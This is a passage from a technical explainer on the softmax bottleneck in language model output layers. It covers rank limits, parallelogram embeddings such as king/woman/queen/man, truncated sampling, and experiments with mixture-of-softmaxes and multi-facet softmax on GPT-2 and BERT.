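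The number of dimensions does not explain which models have such tokens. The affected Helsinki models have 512 dimensions, but so do many of the unaffected Edinburgh models, and some of the unaffected Bergamot models have only 256. With 10,000 random embeddings, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above about 30 dimensions. Training must therefore have arranged the embeddings unusually in the affected models.

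This also makes it doubtful that all the words Demeter and colleagues identified as interior at 200 dimensions really were. But Grivas and colleagues did not test those recurrent models, and trained embeddings are not random.

A word that passes the test can rank first for some hidden state, but the model's earlier layers might never produce that state. Grivas and colleagues suspect that the words their quick search has trouble ranking first are also hard to rank first through training. That would be a learning difficulty, like the one in Godey and Artzi's invented language.

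### Counting the possible orders

Ranking first is only one aspect of a model's output. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted all the orders in which a single direction can rank a set of points. For an output layer without biases, these are the orders in which some hidden state can rank the words. If Q(n, D) is the number of possible orders of n words in D dimensions, then

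Q(n, D) = Q(n − 1, D) + (n − 1)·Q(n − 1, D − 1).

The formula describes what happens when one word joins n − 1 others. The new word can tie with each of them, which adds n − 1 boundaries between orders. On each boundary, the two tied words count as one and there is one dimension fewer, so the boundary crosses Q(n − 1, D − 1) of the existing regions and splits each in two.

Grivas and colleagues list the resulting numbers:

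| Words | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 7 | 42 | 352 | 1,512 | 5,040 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 3,628,800 |

A model can rank its n tokens in any order if its number of dimensions, D, is at least n − 1. Real models have far fewer dimensions. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model with 32,000 tokens and 400 dimensions can produce 4.4 × 10^2,608 orders out of about 10^130,271. The orders a model can produce are so rare that a complete ranking of the vocabulary can identify the model that produced it.

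Nearly all of the rankings that a model cannot produce differ from possible ones only among words that nobody would choose. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues tested random tables of 10,000 embeddings with 100 dimensions. When the top few words were chosen and ordered at random, the result was usually possible, but the share of possible results fell abruptly between the top 9 and the top 16. Trained models with similar embeddings can have much longer lists in common. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the top 2,481 words were the shortest list that its instruction-tuned version could not produce.

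Cover's count holds only for points in general position, which excludes special arrangements such as parallel offsets. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues describe this condition as requiring every set of D embeddings to be linearly independent, but that is not quite sufficient. In two dimensions, the embeddings man = (2, 1), woman = (1, 2), king = (5, 4) and queen = (4, 5) meet that requirement but form a parallelogram, so they allow only 8 orders instead of 12.

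### Errors in the tail and truncated sampling

The tail of a next-word distribution consists of the many tokens with very low probabilities. Small errors in their probabilities can add up. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of 0.000002, a program that samples from the full distribution will choose one of them 10 percent of the time.

Most text generators therefore use truncated sampling, which discards all tokens below some probability and samples from the rest. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) argue that truncation works partly because it removes errors caused by the rank bound. When a model has too few dimensions to match every context, raising the score of one token also raises the scores of tokens with similar embeddings. After the word "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives *Swift* a probability of 0.43. It also gives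 the fragment *Sw* 0.0022, more than the 0.0017 it gives *Hanson*, probably because the embedding of *Sw* is close to that of *Swift*.

Their first theorem shows when truncation is safe. Suppose that in some context the model gives every token at least exp(−δ) times its true probability. The tokens with nonzero true probability then receive at least exp(−δ) in total, which leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for all the others. Discarding every token to which the model gives at most this much probability therefore removes all tokens whose true probability is zero. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 4.9 percent.

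This explains why truncation can help, but it does not justify the levels that people use. The best fixed levels that Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues found for GPT-2 were 0.0003 and 0.0009. The theorem would guarantee that these are safe only if the model gave every token at least 99.9 percent of its true probability. In the jester's sentence, GPT-2 gives *woman* 0.05, perhaps a tenth of the right value. The safe level would then be 0.9, which would remove every word, including *king* at 0.70.

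A single probability cut-off also can't remove a bad token without removing every less probable good token. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses the output embeddings as well. If the model has found the best hidden state for a context, the average output embedding is the same under the model's probabilities and the true ones. So a token must have a true probability above zero if every distribution that gives it zero probability has a different average from the model's.

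Their toy model has one dimension and three tokens, with embeddings of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. It gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, which makes the average embedding about 0.58. The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) has the same average, so the first token's true probability could be zero. If no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's, every distribution with this average gives some probability to both the second and third tokens. The method therefore rejects the first token and keeps the third, although the model gives the first nearly twice the probability.

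This method fails when the four words form an exact parallelogram. If the right answer is *king* or *woman* with equal probability, the best the model can do is give all four words a probability of 0.25. The average embedding is then the centre of the parallelogram. It would be the same if the right answer were *queen* or *man*, so the average does not show which diagonal pair is correct.

In experiments with four sizes of GPT-2, the method's advantage was small. It scored 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 higher than a similar cut-off rule on similarity to human text when both kept only fairly likely tokens. At one setting, human judges preferred its text 48 percent of the time and the other rule's text 47 percent of the time. At another, the figures were 43 and 38 percent. But the method's similarity score rose when it used more of the information in the embeddings, which suggests that the rank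 bound causes some of the errors in the tail.

Truncation also lets the output exceed the rank bound. As Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues added contexts, the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities stopped rising at about 1,600, the model's number of dimensions. After truncation, the rank kept growing far beyond 1,600. A higher rank doesn't make the probabilities more accurate, since deleting tokens at random would raise it too. But the increase may help explain why developers have seldom felt a need for output layers of higher rank.

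### What more dimensions change

For a vocabulary of V tokens, all the limits that come from having too few dimensions would disappear if the embeddings had V − 1 dimensions and were in general position. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so it would need 50,256 dimensions, though most of the practical effects fade with far fewer.

| Limit | What it rules out | Effect of adding dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank bound | Matching the true probabilities in every context | The smallest possible error shrinks |
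| Interior word | That word ranking first | Interior words become rare |
| Number of orders | Most complete rankings of the vocabulary | Longer lists of top words can appear in any order |
| Exact parallelogram | Ranking both words of a diagonal pair above the other two | None, if the parallelogram remains exact |

A parallelogram needs only four words in any number of dimensions, whereas a shortage of dimensions guarantees an affine dependence only among D + 2 or more words, where D is the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, that means any 770 tokens, and in a model with 4,096 dimensions, any 4,098. Enclosing a word on all sides also takes at least D + 1 others, which is why interior words become rare as D grows.

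In any number of dimensions, an exact linear dependence among a few word embeddings can also keep a single word from ranking first. For example, *the* cannot rank first if its embedding lies exactly halfway between those of *all* and *of*. Chang and McCallum's Theorem 1 covers such cases as well as parallelograms.

Extra dimensions allow four embeddings to be independent but do not guarantee it. The equation king + woman = queen + man has to hold in every dimension, so a new dimension breaks the parallelogram only if training gives the four words values there that violate the equation. If those values reflect the same regularities in text as the rest of the embedding, they may nearly satisfy the equation too. This fits Chang and McCallum's finding that larger models did not consistently have more independent embeddings.

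## Tests of the argument on GPT-2 and BERT

Real embeddings form only approximate parallelograms, so we cannot tell from algebra alone whether a language model will fail on sentences like the jester's. In 2022, Chang and McCallum tested this by training GPT-2 Small on thousands of sentences with two right answers. They compared its standard output layer with layers that a parallelogram does not restrict. Their results are for a small, old model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has hidden states of only 768 numbers.

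### Averaging several softmaxes

Yang and colleagues had proposed the mixture of softmaxes in 2017. This output layer turns the hidden state into several vectors, each with its own learned linear map. It applies the softmax to each vector separately and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. With three vectors,

P(token) = π₁·P₁(token) + π₂·P₂(token) + π₃·P₃(token).

The weights π add up to 1 and depend on the text. All three softmaxes use the same output embeddings.

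Two vectors are enough for the jester's sentence. Take the toy embeddings man = (0, 0), woman = (0, 1), king = (1, 0) and queen = (1, 1), and give both vectors a weight of one half:

| | *king* | *woman* | *queen* | *man* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of (5, −5) | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Softmax of (−5, 5) | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Average of the two softmaxes | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
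| Softmax of the average vector, (0, 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each of the first two rows comes from a single vector, so the product of the probabilities of *king* and *woman* equals the product for *queen* and *man*. In the third row, the first product is about 5,500 times the second. The equality depends on all four logits coming from the same vector, and averaging probabilities from different vectors breaks it.

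The last row shows why the average has to come after the softmax. Yang and colleagues also tried a "mixture of contexts", which averages the vectors before the softmax. The result is still a single vector, so the limit remains.

### Multi-facet softmax

Chang and McCallum argue that the mixture of softmaxes has a weakness of its own, because all its vectors are linear functions of one hidden state. If the map that produces the first vector is invertible, that vector determines the hidden state and therefore all the other vectors. A model whose first two vectors point at *woman* and *king* in one text could not have them point at *woman* and *knight* in another. This follows only if the first vector is identical in both texts. A slightly different first vector could accompany a very different second one, so the mixture is more flexible than their argument implies, though still less flexible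 than it looks.

The paper's own design, multi-facet softmax, also averages three softmaxes but makes two changes. First, it takes the nine vectors from the network's last three layers at the last three positions, compresses them into one vector and attaches that to the usual hidden state. This doubles the number of inputs, so one output vector no longer determines the others.

The second change divides the vocabulary into four partitions, with tokens 0, 4, 8 and so on in the first, tokens 1, 5, 9 and so on in the second, and the rest assigned the same way. In one of the three softmaxes, each partition has its own vector. The parallelogram restricts that softmax only if *king*, *woman*, *queen* and *man* all fall into the same partition, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if token numbers were random. The other two softmaxes keep the whole vocabulary together, because a model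 that scores similar words with unrelated vectors loses useful information about their similarity.

### Sentences with two right answers

The test sentences come from templates such as "Between the … and the …, I decided to first talk to the". Chang and McCallum wrote four templates for people and four for places and filled them with words from the Google analogy set. They used its male–female pairs, which they call "family", both lists of capitals, and the list of American cities and states. They left out currencies because currency pairs often fail to form parallelograms.

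The embeddings of *Paris*, *France*, *Berlin* and *Germany* should satisfy Paris + Germany = France + Berlin. *Paris*/*Germany* is therefore a diagonal pair, while *Paris*/*France* and *Paris*/*Berlin* are edge pairs. Each pair appears in both orders, and each sentence appears once with each of its two words as the answer. The correct probability is therefore 0.5 for each word, and if both words are single tokens, the lowest possible perplexity is 2. An exact parallelogram would raise this minimum to 4 for diagonal pairs and leave it at 2 for edge pairs.

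Edge pairs are an important control because several right answers are harder to learn than one, even without a parallelogram. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) compared the open models OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B on ordinary text. Among texts of similar estimated frequency, the 1B model's predictions differed more from the 13B model's where the 13B model's predictions were spread over more tokens. Diagonal and edge pairs both have two right answers and use the same words equally often, so this added difficulty should be about the same for both.

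Chang and McCallum trained each version of GPT-2 Small to predict only the last word of each sentence, making ten passes through 122,000 sentences. They used half of each relation's word pairs, such as *Paris*–*France*, for training. Each test sentence comes from an analogy between two pairs from the other half, so the model has to learn the general rule that either word mentioned can come next.

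They also froze the output embeddings, because otherwise the model would quickly memorise the training sentences and do much worse on new ones. Freezing them makes the test more direct, since the model has to find hidden states that suit the embeddings it learned from ordinary text. It also makes the test harder than ordinary training, in which the embeddings can adjust.

### Diagonal and edge pairs

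These are the perplexities on the test sentences:

| Relation | Diagonal, standard layer | Diagonal, mixture of softmaxes | Edge, standard layer | Edge, mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| All capitals | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Cities and states | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

For well-known capitals, the mixture of softmaxes lowers perplexity by 34 percent on diagonal pairs and by only 7 percent on edge pairs, as the argument predicts. The difference is smaller for the full set of capitals (20 and 11 percent) and for cities and states (18 and 10 percent).

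For family words, the relation that includes *king* and *woman*, there is no such difference. The mixture lowers perplexity by 4 percent on diagonal pairs and 5 percent on edge pairs. The mixture's perplexity on diagonal family words is still 2.82, even though a parallelogram does not restrict it. Either something else makes these sentences hard to predict, or the mixture did not learn to use its extra flexibility.

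Some evidence supports the second explanation. Multi-facet softmax without partitions reached 2.52 on diagonal family words, possibly because the additional inputs let its vectors move more freely. With partitions it reached 2.63, which Chang and McCallum attribute to slight overfitting. Both values are still well above 2.

The numbers for family words and well-known capitals are also less certain than the size of the test suggests. The Google set has only 23 word pairs for each of these relations, so the test includes about a dozen of each, and the paper gives no margins of error for this experiment.

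Several values in the table are below 2, which should be impossible for a choice between two equally likely words. This is probably because Chang and McCallum average the loss over all the tokens in a word, as described in the paper's appendix. Suppose the model gives the first token of a two-token name a probability of 0.5 and then predicts the second with near certainty. The losses are about 0.69 and 0, so the average is about 0.35 and the perplexity is about 1.41. The names of obscure capitals are more likely than *Paris* to consist of several tokens, which fits the low values for the list of all capitals.

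This averaging should affect diagonal and edge pairs equally, since they use the same words. But the well-known capitals are a more direct test than the full list, because a name with several tokens cannot be the corner of a parallelogram in the output layer.

Most family words are probably single tokens in GPT-2, so their perplexity can be compared with the minimum of 4 for an exact parallelogram. The standard layer's perplexity is 2.95, well below that minimum. A perplexity this low requires h·ε, the dot product of the hidden state and the residual, to average at least 1.5 in favour of the right pair.

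### Paris or Germany

One prediction that Chang and McCallum print allows a closer look at the residual. The speaker in the text has visited Paris and Germany and prefers one of them, and the next word should name it. These are the probabilities for that word:

| | *Paris* | *Germany* | *France* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layer | 0.893 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Multi-facet softmax | 0.544 | 0.389 | 0.064 |
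| – its first softmax | 0.979 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| – its second softmax | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| – its third softmax | below 0.005 | 0.852 | 0.139 |

The three softmaxes in multi-facet softmax make different predictions, as intended. Two predict *Paris* and the third predicts countries. Almost all of the probability of *Germany* comes from the third softmax, so that softmax must have a weight of about 0.46.

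The standard layer ranks *France* above *Germany*, although the sentence does not mention France. Chang and McCallum conclude that the right distribution is hard to learn with a single softmax. This is a careful way to put it, because the same numbers show that the four embeddings are far from an exact parallelogram, which would require

P(Paris)·P(Germany) = P(France)·P(Berlin).

*Paris*, *France* and *Germany* together have a probability of 0.971, which leaves at most 0.029 for *Berlin*. The left side is 0.893·0.033 = 0.0295, and the right side is at most 0.045·0.029 = 0.0013. The left side is therefore at least 22 times as large as the right, or 21 times after allowing for rounding. The true ratio is probably higher, because the remaining 0.029 also covers every other word.

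If the four words formed an exact parallelogram and *Paris* had a probability of 0.893, *Germany* could have a probability of at most 0.003 and would have to rank last. Its actual probability is eleven times that limit, and *Berlin* ranks below it.

The logarithm of the ratio is h·ε, which here is at least 3. With a value of 3, *Paris* and *Germany* could each have a probability of about 0.41, leaving about 0.09 each for *France* and *Berlin*. That would be imperfect, but far better than 0.893 and 0.033. The relation among these four embeddings allows this, but the hidden state would have to keep its component along the residual while making *Paris* and *Germany* equally likely, without raising the probability of unrelated words.

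### Nouns without an analogy

If only parallelograms caused the problem, a mixture of softmaxes should not help with pairs like *banana* and *lemon*. Chang and McCallum tested such pairs with sentences like "I love the banana and the lemon, and my favorite is the". The nouns came from a collection of 25,498 pairs with many kinds of relation, including synonyms, opposites and random pairs. They split the collection in half by the cosine similarity of the two nouns' output embeddings.

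| Output layer | Dissimilar nouns | Similar nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.97 | 2.16 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.81 | 2.05 |
| Multi-facet softmax | 1.79 | 2.02 |

The mixture lowers perplexity by 8 percent for dissimilar nouns and 5 percent for similar ones. These reductions are about the same as those for edge pairs, so they probably reflect a general advantage of using several vectors. Only the larger reductions for diagonal pairs of places need another explanation.

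Distance could explain part of the gap between diagonal and edge pairs. In any parallelogram, the squares of the two diagonals have the same sum as the squares of the four sides, so diagonal pairs are further apart on average than edge pairs. The mixture also helps more with dissimilar nouns, which tend to be further apart, but the difference between similar and dissimilar nouns is only 3 percentage points. Distance might explain some of the 8 or 9 points that separate diagonal from edge pairs for all capitals and for cities and states, but it is unlikely to explain the 27 points for well-known capitals.

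A very uneven prediction does not require a parallelogram either. After a sentence in which a woman decides to pursue either the militia or the enemy, the standard layer gave *enemy* a probability of 0.860 and *militia* 0.111, while multi-facet softmax gave them 0.535 and 0.433. Chang and McCallum acknowledge that there may be no other words between these two in the embedding space.

### Sentences that need an analogy

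Using several vectors could also be a disadvantage if the model then made less use of the regular arrangement of the embeddings. To test this, Chang and McCallum wrote sentences whose answer depends on that arrangement, such as "Miami is not in Wisconsin but is in", which should continue with *Florida*. The model has to combine information about *Miami* with the fact that the answer is a state. A single vector should be enough because there is only one right answer.

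| Output layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.50 |
| Multi-facet softmax without partitions | 2.54 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.59 |
| Multi-facet softmax | 2.88 |

The standard layer did best, so the alternatives are not better at everything. The partitions reduced performance the most. They separate words like *Florida* and *Wisconsin* from other states, which helps when such words compete but hurts when their similarity is informative.

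### Where the gains occur in ordinary text

The template sentences are artificial, so Chang and McCallum also looked for multi-mode distributions in Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Their method starts with the weighted average of a model's several vectors. If the model's likely words are all in one region, the words nearest this average should be the likely ones. If the likely words are in separate regions, the average falls between them and the words nearest it are less likely.

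The researchers divided the model's total probability for the 20 words nearest the average by its total for the 20 most likely words. They called a prediction multi-mode if this ratio was below 0.9. In an example with two words instead of 20, the model's top two predictions in an article on mathematics are *project* (0.096) and *hom* (0.049), but the words nearest the average are *hom* and *dual* (0.046). The ratio is (0.049 + 0.046)/(0.096 + 0.049) ≈ 0.66.

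The next table shows how much each alternative lowered the average loss compared with the standard layer. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the part of the total gain that came from multi-mode predictions.

| Alternative and text | Multi-mode predictions | Gain there | Gain elsewhere | Part of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-facet softmax, OpenWebText | 10.0% | 0.065 | 0.021 | 26% |
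| Multi-facet softmax, Wikipedia | 5.9% | 0.100 | 0.022 | 22% |
| Mixture of softmaxes, OpenWebText | 3.2% | 0.011 | 0.006 | 5% |
| Mixture of softmaxes, Wikipedia | 3.1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 8% |

Gains per prediction were 1.7 to 4.6 times as large when the distribution had several modes as when it did not, which supports the geometric explanation. But multi-mode predictions are rare, and 74 to 95 percent of the total gain came from other predictions. The explanation accounts better for the effect of the partitions. When Chang and McCallum compared multi-facet softmax with and without partitions, the gain from adding them was seven to nine times as large for multi-mode predictions as for others. Multi-mode predictions contributed 35 to 44 percent of the total gain in that comparison.

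The method also has a weakness, because it classifies each prediction by the output of the improved model. That model can differ most from a single vector on the predictions where it uses its vectors in different ways. If these texts are harder in general, they also have more loss to remove, whatever the cause.

Few multi-mode cases in ordinary text are likely to involve analogies. In one example, an article about software products called "Elastic Endpoint Security" and "Elastic SIEM" contains the phrase "are now referred to as", followed by *Elastic*. Multi-facet softmax gives *Elastic* a probability of 0.220, while the standard layer's top three words are *the*, *E* and *End*. The candidates here include the product name and ordinary words like *the*, and no parallelogram is involved.

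Multi-facet softmax also lowered perplexity more in the 14 percent of OpenWebText that is not in English, by 5.0 percent compared with 2.1 percent in the English text. Chang and McCallum suggest that GPT-2 learned its embeddings mostly from English, so tokens that are good alternatives in other languages may be far apart.

### Smaller gains in BERT

BERT (Google, 2018) predicts blanked-out words anywhere in a sentence, so it can use the text on both sides of the blank. Chang and McCallum expected this extra context to remove much of the ambiguity that GPT-2 faces. Their slides add "which makes him pleased" after the jester's choice, and they consider *king* the best answer given this hint.

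On Wikipedia, multi-facet softmax lowered the perplexity of BERT Base from 5.87 to 5.82, which was 4.5 percent of the difference between BERT Base and BERT Large. For GPT-2, the reduction was about 15 percent of the difference between Small and Medium. BERT's smaller gain fits the prediction, although BERT Base and BERT Large had different amounts of additional training.

Some of BERT's gain comes from the nine internal vectors rather than from using several softmaxes. Giving these vectors to the standard layer lowered perplexity to 5.852, compared with 5.854 for the mixture of softmaxes. The partitions had no measurable effect on BERT Base. These experiments used no template sentences, so they are evidence about ambiguity in general, not about parallelograms.

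Chang and McCallum also tested GPT-2 Medium on questions with many acceptable answers, such as what people usually do before leaving for work, where the most common answers are showering (0.43) and having breakfast (0.30). They generated 150 answers per question and compared them with people's answers. Multi-facet softmax scored between 0 and 1.5 percentage points higher than the standard layer, depending on the measure, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.8 points. The improvement was therefore small, even though the task seems well suited to an output layer that represents several modes better.

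### Impossible to represent or hard to learn

Chang and McCallum's title says that the softmax bottleneck makes language models "unable to represent" multi-mode distributions. This is true for exact parallelograms. But in the Paris example, the embeddings are only nearly dependent, and the residual is large enough to allow a much better prediction than the model made. This suggests that the model failed to learn that prediction. Chang and McCallum acknowledge that models may not learn to produce the best hidden state even when one exists.

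Zucchet and colleagues proved that, with ideal embeddings and hidden states, 2k dimensions are enough to represent every choice of k equally likely tokens. Two right answers need only four dimensions, and GPT-2 Small has 768, so the number of dimensions is not the obstacle. In the ideal arrangement for two answers, the line between any two embeddings is an edge of the convex hull. A parallelogram rules this out because its diagonals cross, so neither can be an edge. Training on ordinary text does not strongly push the embeddings toward a good arrangement.

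The training results only partly fit this reading. The standard layer had a higher perplexity than the alternatives on both the training sentences and the new ones, so poor generalisation is not the whole problem. Its validation perplexity also rose quickly when training continued. A model that cannot learn a general rule for moving its hidden state along thousands of different residuals might instead learn a separate adjustment for each training pair, which would not help with new pairs. But a hard limit on what the embeddings allow could also keep the training perplexity high.

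One could test the embeddings directly, without the rest of the network, by holding them fixed and searching for the hidden state that gives *Paris* and *Germany* the highest equal probabilities. The paper reports no such search, but the problem is convex, so a standard program would find the best solution. If both probabilities were nearly 0.5, GPT-2's embeddings would permit the right answer and the error would come from the earlier layers.

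### Later tests

Wan, Zhang and Bansal (2023), in *HistAlign*, reused the diagonal-pair sentences with GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. They measured how often both words were among the model's top 2, 5, 10 or 25 predictions, instead of measuring perplexity. The top-2 score is closer to the original claim because it depends only on rank and does not penalise an uneven split of probability between the right words. They report that the problem exists in pretrained models of various sizes and remains after further training. This is useful support from a different research group, but it concerns the same family of models.

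Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, tried the jester's sentence on GPT-3.5, a much larger model whose hidden states, by their account, contain about 12,000 numbers. *Woman* received a probability of about 67 percent and *queen* only a small one. In other examples, changing the order of the options in the text could change the most likely word. They conclude that greater size reduces the softmax bottleneck but does not completely solve it.

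The low probability of *queen* is good evidence that the problem has shrunk. The uneven split is weak evidence that it remains, because language models often favour one of two equally good options for other reasons. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) told models that a bag held 98 blue and 99 red marbles and asked for the colour of one drawn at random. GPT-4o gave *red* a probability of 99.7 percent instead of the correct 50.2 percent, even though *red* and *blue* are not opposite corners of any obvious analogy.

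Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often chose the first option mentioned and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of the numbers in the text. They also found that training models to follow instructions made their predictions too concentrated. Either tendency could produce GPT-3.5's preference for *woman*. Comparing diagonal with edge pairs, as the original experiment did, would separate these tendencies from the effect of a parallelogram, but none of these later studies makes that comparison.

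## Output layers designed to avoid the limit

If the embeddings of *king*, *woman*, *queen* and *man* form an exact parallelogram, a model that scores all four words with one vector cannot rank both *king* and *woman* above both *queen* and *man*. Researchers have designed several output layers to relax the softmax bottleneck, but some of them still have this limit.

| Output layer | What it changes | Can *king* and *woman* be the top two? |
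|---|---|---|
| Non-linear output function | Rescales every logit | No |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Averages distributions from several vectors | Yes |
| Context partition | Scores words in the text with a second vector | Yes, unless the text contains all four words or none |
| Copy head | Adds probability to words in the text | Yes, if the text contains *king* or *woman* |

### Rescaling the logits

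The rank bound exists because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, which leaves the logits minus one number per context. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, therefore replaced the exponential with a different function. A token with the logit z gets a probability proportional to

exp(z)·σ(z),

where σ is the logistic function, which skip-gram also uses. The logarithm of this product is 2z − log(1 + exp(z)). It rises with a slope of about 2 when z is very negative and about 1 when z is large, and this bend is enough to raise the rank.

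In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (Ganea, Gelly and colleagues, 2019), the model learns the function during training. The function consists of about 100,000 straight segments, each with its own positive slope.

Both functions always increase, so a higher logit always means a higher probability. Ganea and colleagues required this "to preserve the ranking/order of logits", but it also leaves the limit in place. If no hidden state gives *king* and *woman* the two highest logits, no increasing function can give them the two highest probabilities. The parallelogram still allows only 8 of the 24 orders of its four words.

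The limit on the probabilities can change a little. Suppose that *king* and *woman* are equally likely, so their logits are equal. The logits of *queen* and *man* have the same sum, so at least one of them is as high as that of *king*. Three words then have at least the probability of *king*, which can be at most 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the softmax. Here are the probabilities when the logits are 1 for *king* and *woman*, 2 for *queen* and 0 for *man*:

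| Output function | *king* | *woman* | *queen* | *man* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.534 | 0.072 |
| Sigsoftmax | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.593 | 0.046 |
| Slope of 5 below a logit of 1 and 0.1 above it | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.355 | 0.002 |

The last function comes close to 1/3, but *queen* still ranks first. Sigsoftmax cannot exceed 1/4 because its function curves upward everywhere. Its values for *queen* and *man* therefore always add up to at least as much as its values for an equally likely *king* and *woman*.

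On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the learned function lowered the test perplexity of a recurrent model from 58.37 to 57.25 and lengthened each pass through the training text from about 60 seconds to about 70. A mixture of 15 softmaxes reached 56.43 but took about 150 seconds per pass. In Ganea and colleagues' timings, the mixture took 2.5 times as long as the unmodified model here and 4.6 times as long on the larger WikiText-2, although they call it "several orders of magnitude" more computationally demanding.

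### Higher rank without better predictions

Kanai and colleagues measured the rank of the log-probabilities on the Penn Treebank test text. Their model had hidden states of 400 numbers and a bias, so a softmax could reach a rank of at most 402, and it did. The other functions went far beyond that:

| Output function | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic function alone | 1,304 | 48.9 |
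| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 49.2 |
| ReLU (zero for negative logits) | 8,243 | about 278,000 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,980 | 48.0 |
| Mixture of sigsoftmaxes | 9,986 | 47.7 |

The mixtures have the highest ranks and the lowest perplexities, but in the other rows a higher rank does not consistently come with a lower perplexity. ReLU gave a high rank, but its predictions were useless because training was unstable. Sigsoftmax had more than three times the rank of the logistic function but did no better.

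*On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* (Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen, 2021) compared rank with performance across a family of output functions that produce many different ranks. The correlation was fairly weak, and a high rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better perplexity.

This makes rank a poor explanation for the success of the mixture of softmaxes. Chang and McCallum's explanation, based on which words can receive the highest probabilities together, remains possible. A mixture can change these sets of words, while sigsoftmax only raises the rank.

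### Several softmaxes on ordinary text

Chang and McCallum compared both kinds of output layer by continuing to train GPT-2 Small on ordinary text. These are the test perplexities and the time the model needs for one batch of text:

| Output layer | OpenWebText | Wikipedia | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.72 | 24.06 | 84 ms |
| Standard, with nine more internal vectors as input | 18.50 | 23.89 | 87 ms |
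| Sigsoftmax | 18.63 | 24.06 | 91 ms |
| Mixture of three softmaxes | 18.63 | 23.81 | 130 ms |
| Mixture of four softmaxes | 18.61 | 23.77 | 152 ms |
| Multi-facet softmax | 18.29 | 23.45 | 138 ms |

On OpenWebText, sigsoftmax did as well as the mixture of three softmaxes in much less time. But it didn't improve perplexity on Wikipedia, and with GPT-2 Medium it made perplexity worse on both datasets (16.07 instead of 15.89 on OpenWebText). The mixture improved all four results. Its gains fit the geometric explanation, although the mixture also has more parameters and does more computation.

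The gains in GPT-2 Small are small. The mixture of softmaxes lowered its perplexity on OpenWebText by 0.09, compared with more than 5.6 points for a recurrent model on the 1B Word dataset when Yang and colleagues introduced the method. Multi-facet softmax lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity by 0.43, but a single softmax that received the additional internal vectors achieved about half of that reduction, with 3 milliseconds of added computing time.

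Like multi-facet softmax, the mixture helped more with non-English text. It lowered perplexity by 2.3 percent on non-English text and by 0.4 percent on English.

On ProtoQA, a set of questions with many acceptable answers, multi-facet softmax brought only small gains. The largest gain was for the top three answers (36.7 percent instead of 35.2). The mixture scored slightly below the standard layer on four of seven measures.

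### A separate score for words in the text

The jester's sentence contains *king* and *woman* but not *queen* or *man*. A pointer network uses this information by scoring words in the text separately. Pointer networks were popular in recurrent models but became rare once transformers replaced them, because a transformer's attention layers can already copy information from earlier text.

Chang, Yao and colleagues revisited pointer networks in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*. Attention can retrieve the word *king*, but the model must still use its output embeddings to predict the next word. For words already in the text, their pointer network replaces the output embedding with a vector that depends on the context. It computes this vector from the hidden states at the word's earlier positions, averaging if the word occurs more than once.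 *King* and *woman* can therefore have similar vectors in one sentence and different vectors in another.

They also tested a simpler design, the context partition, which keeps the fixed output embeddings but uses one vector for words in the text and another for all other words. Suppose the toy embeddings are man = (0, 0), woman = (0, 1), king = (1, 0) and queen = (1, 1), and the text contains *king* and *woman* but not the other two. If the vector for words in the text is (5, 5) and the other is (0, 0), *king* and *woman* have logits of 5, and *queen* and *man* have logits of 0. The softmax then gives *king* and *woman* a probability of 0.497 each. If (5, 5) were used for all four words, *queen* would get 0.987.

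If the text mentions all four words or none of them, they share a vector again and the limit returns. For such cases, Chang, Yao and colleagues added a "reranker partition", in which the 20 or 100 most likely words share a separate vector. Their example is "My favorite actor is Ryan", which could continue with *Reynolds* or *Gosling*. But *queen* and *man* could easily be among the top 20 words along with *king* and *woman*, so this partition would not reliably separate them.

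The next table gives results for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText. All versions receive the nine additional internal vectors. The perplexities come from a new training run, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Output layer | Perplexity | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.74 | 85.6 ms |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 18.68 | 133.2 ms |
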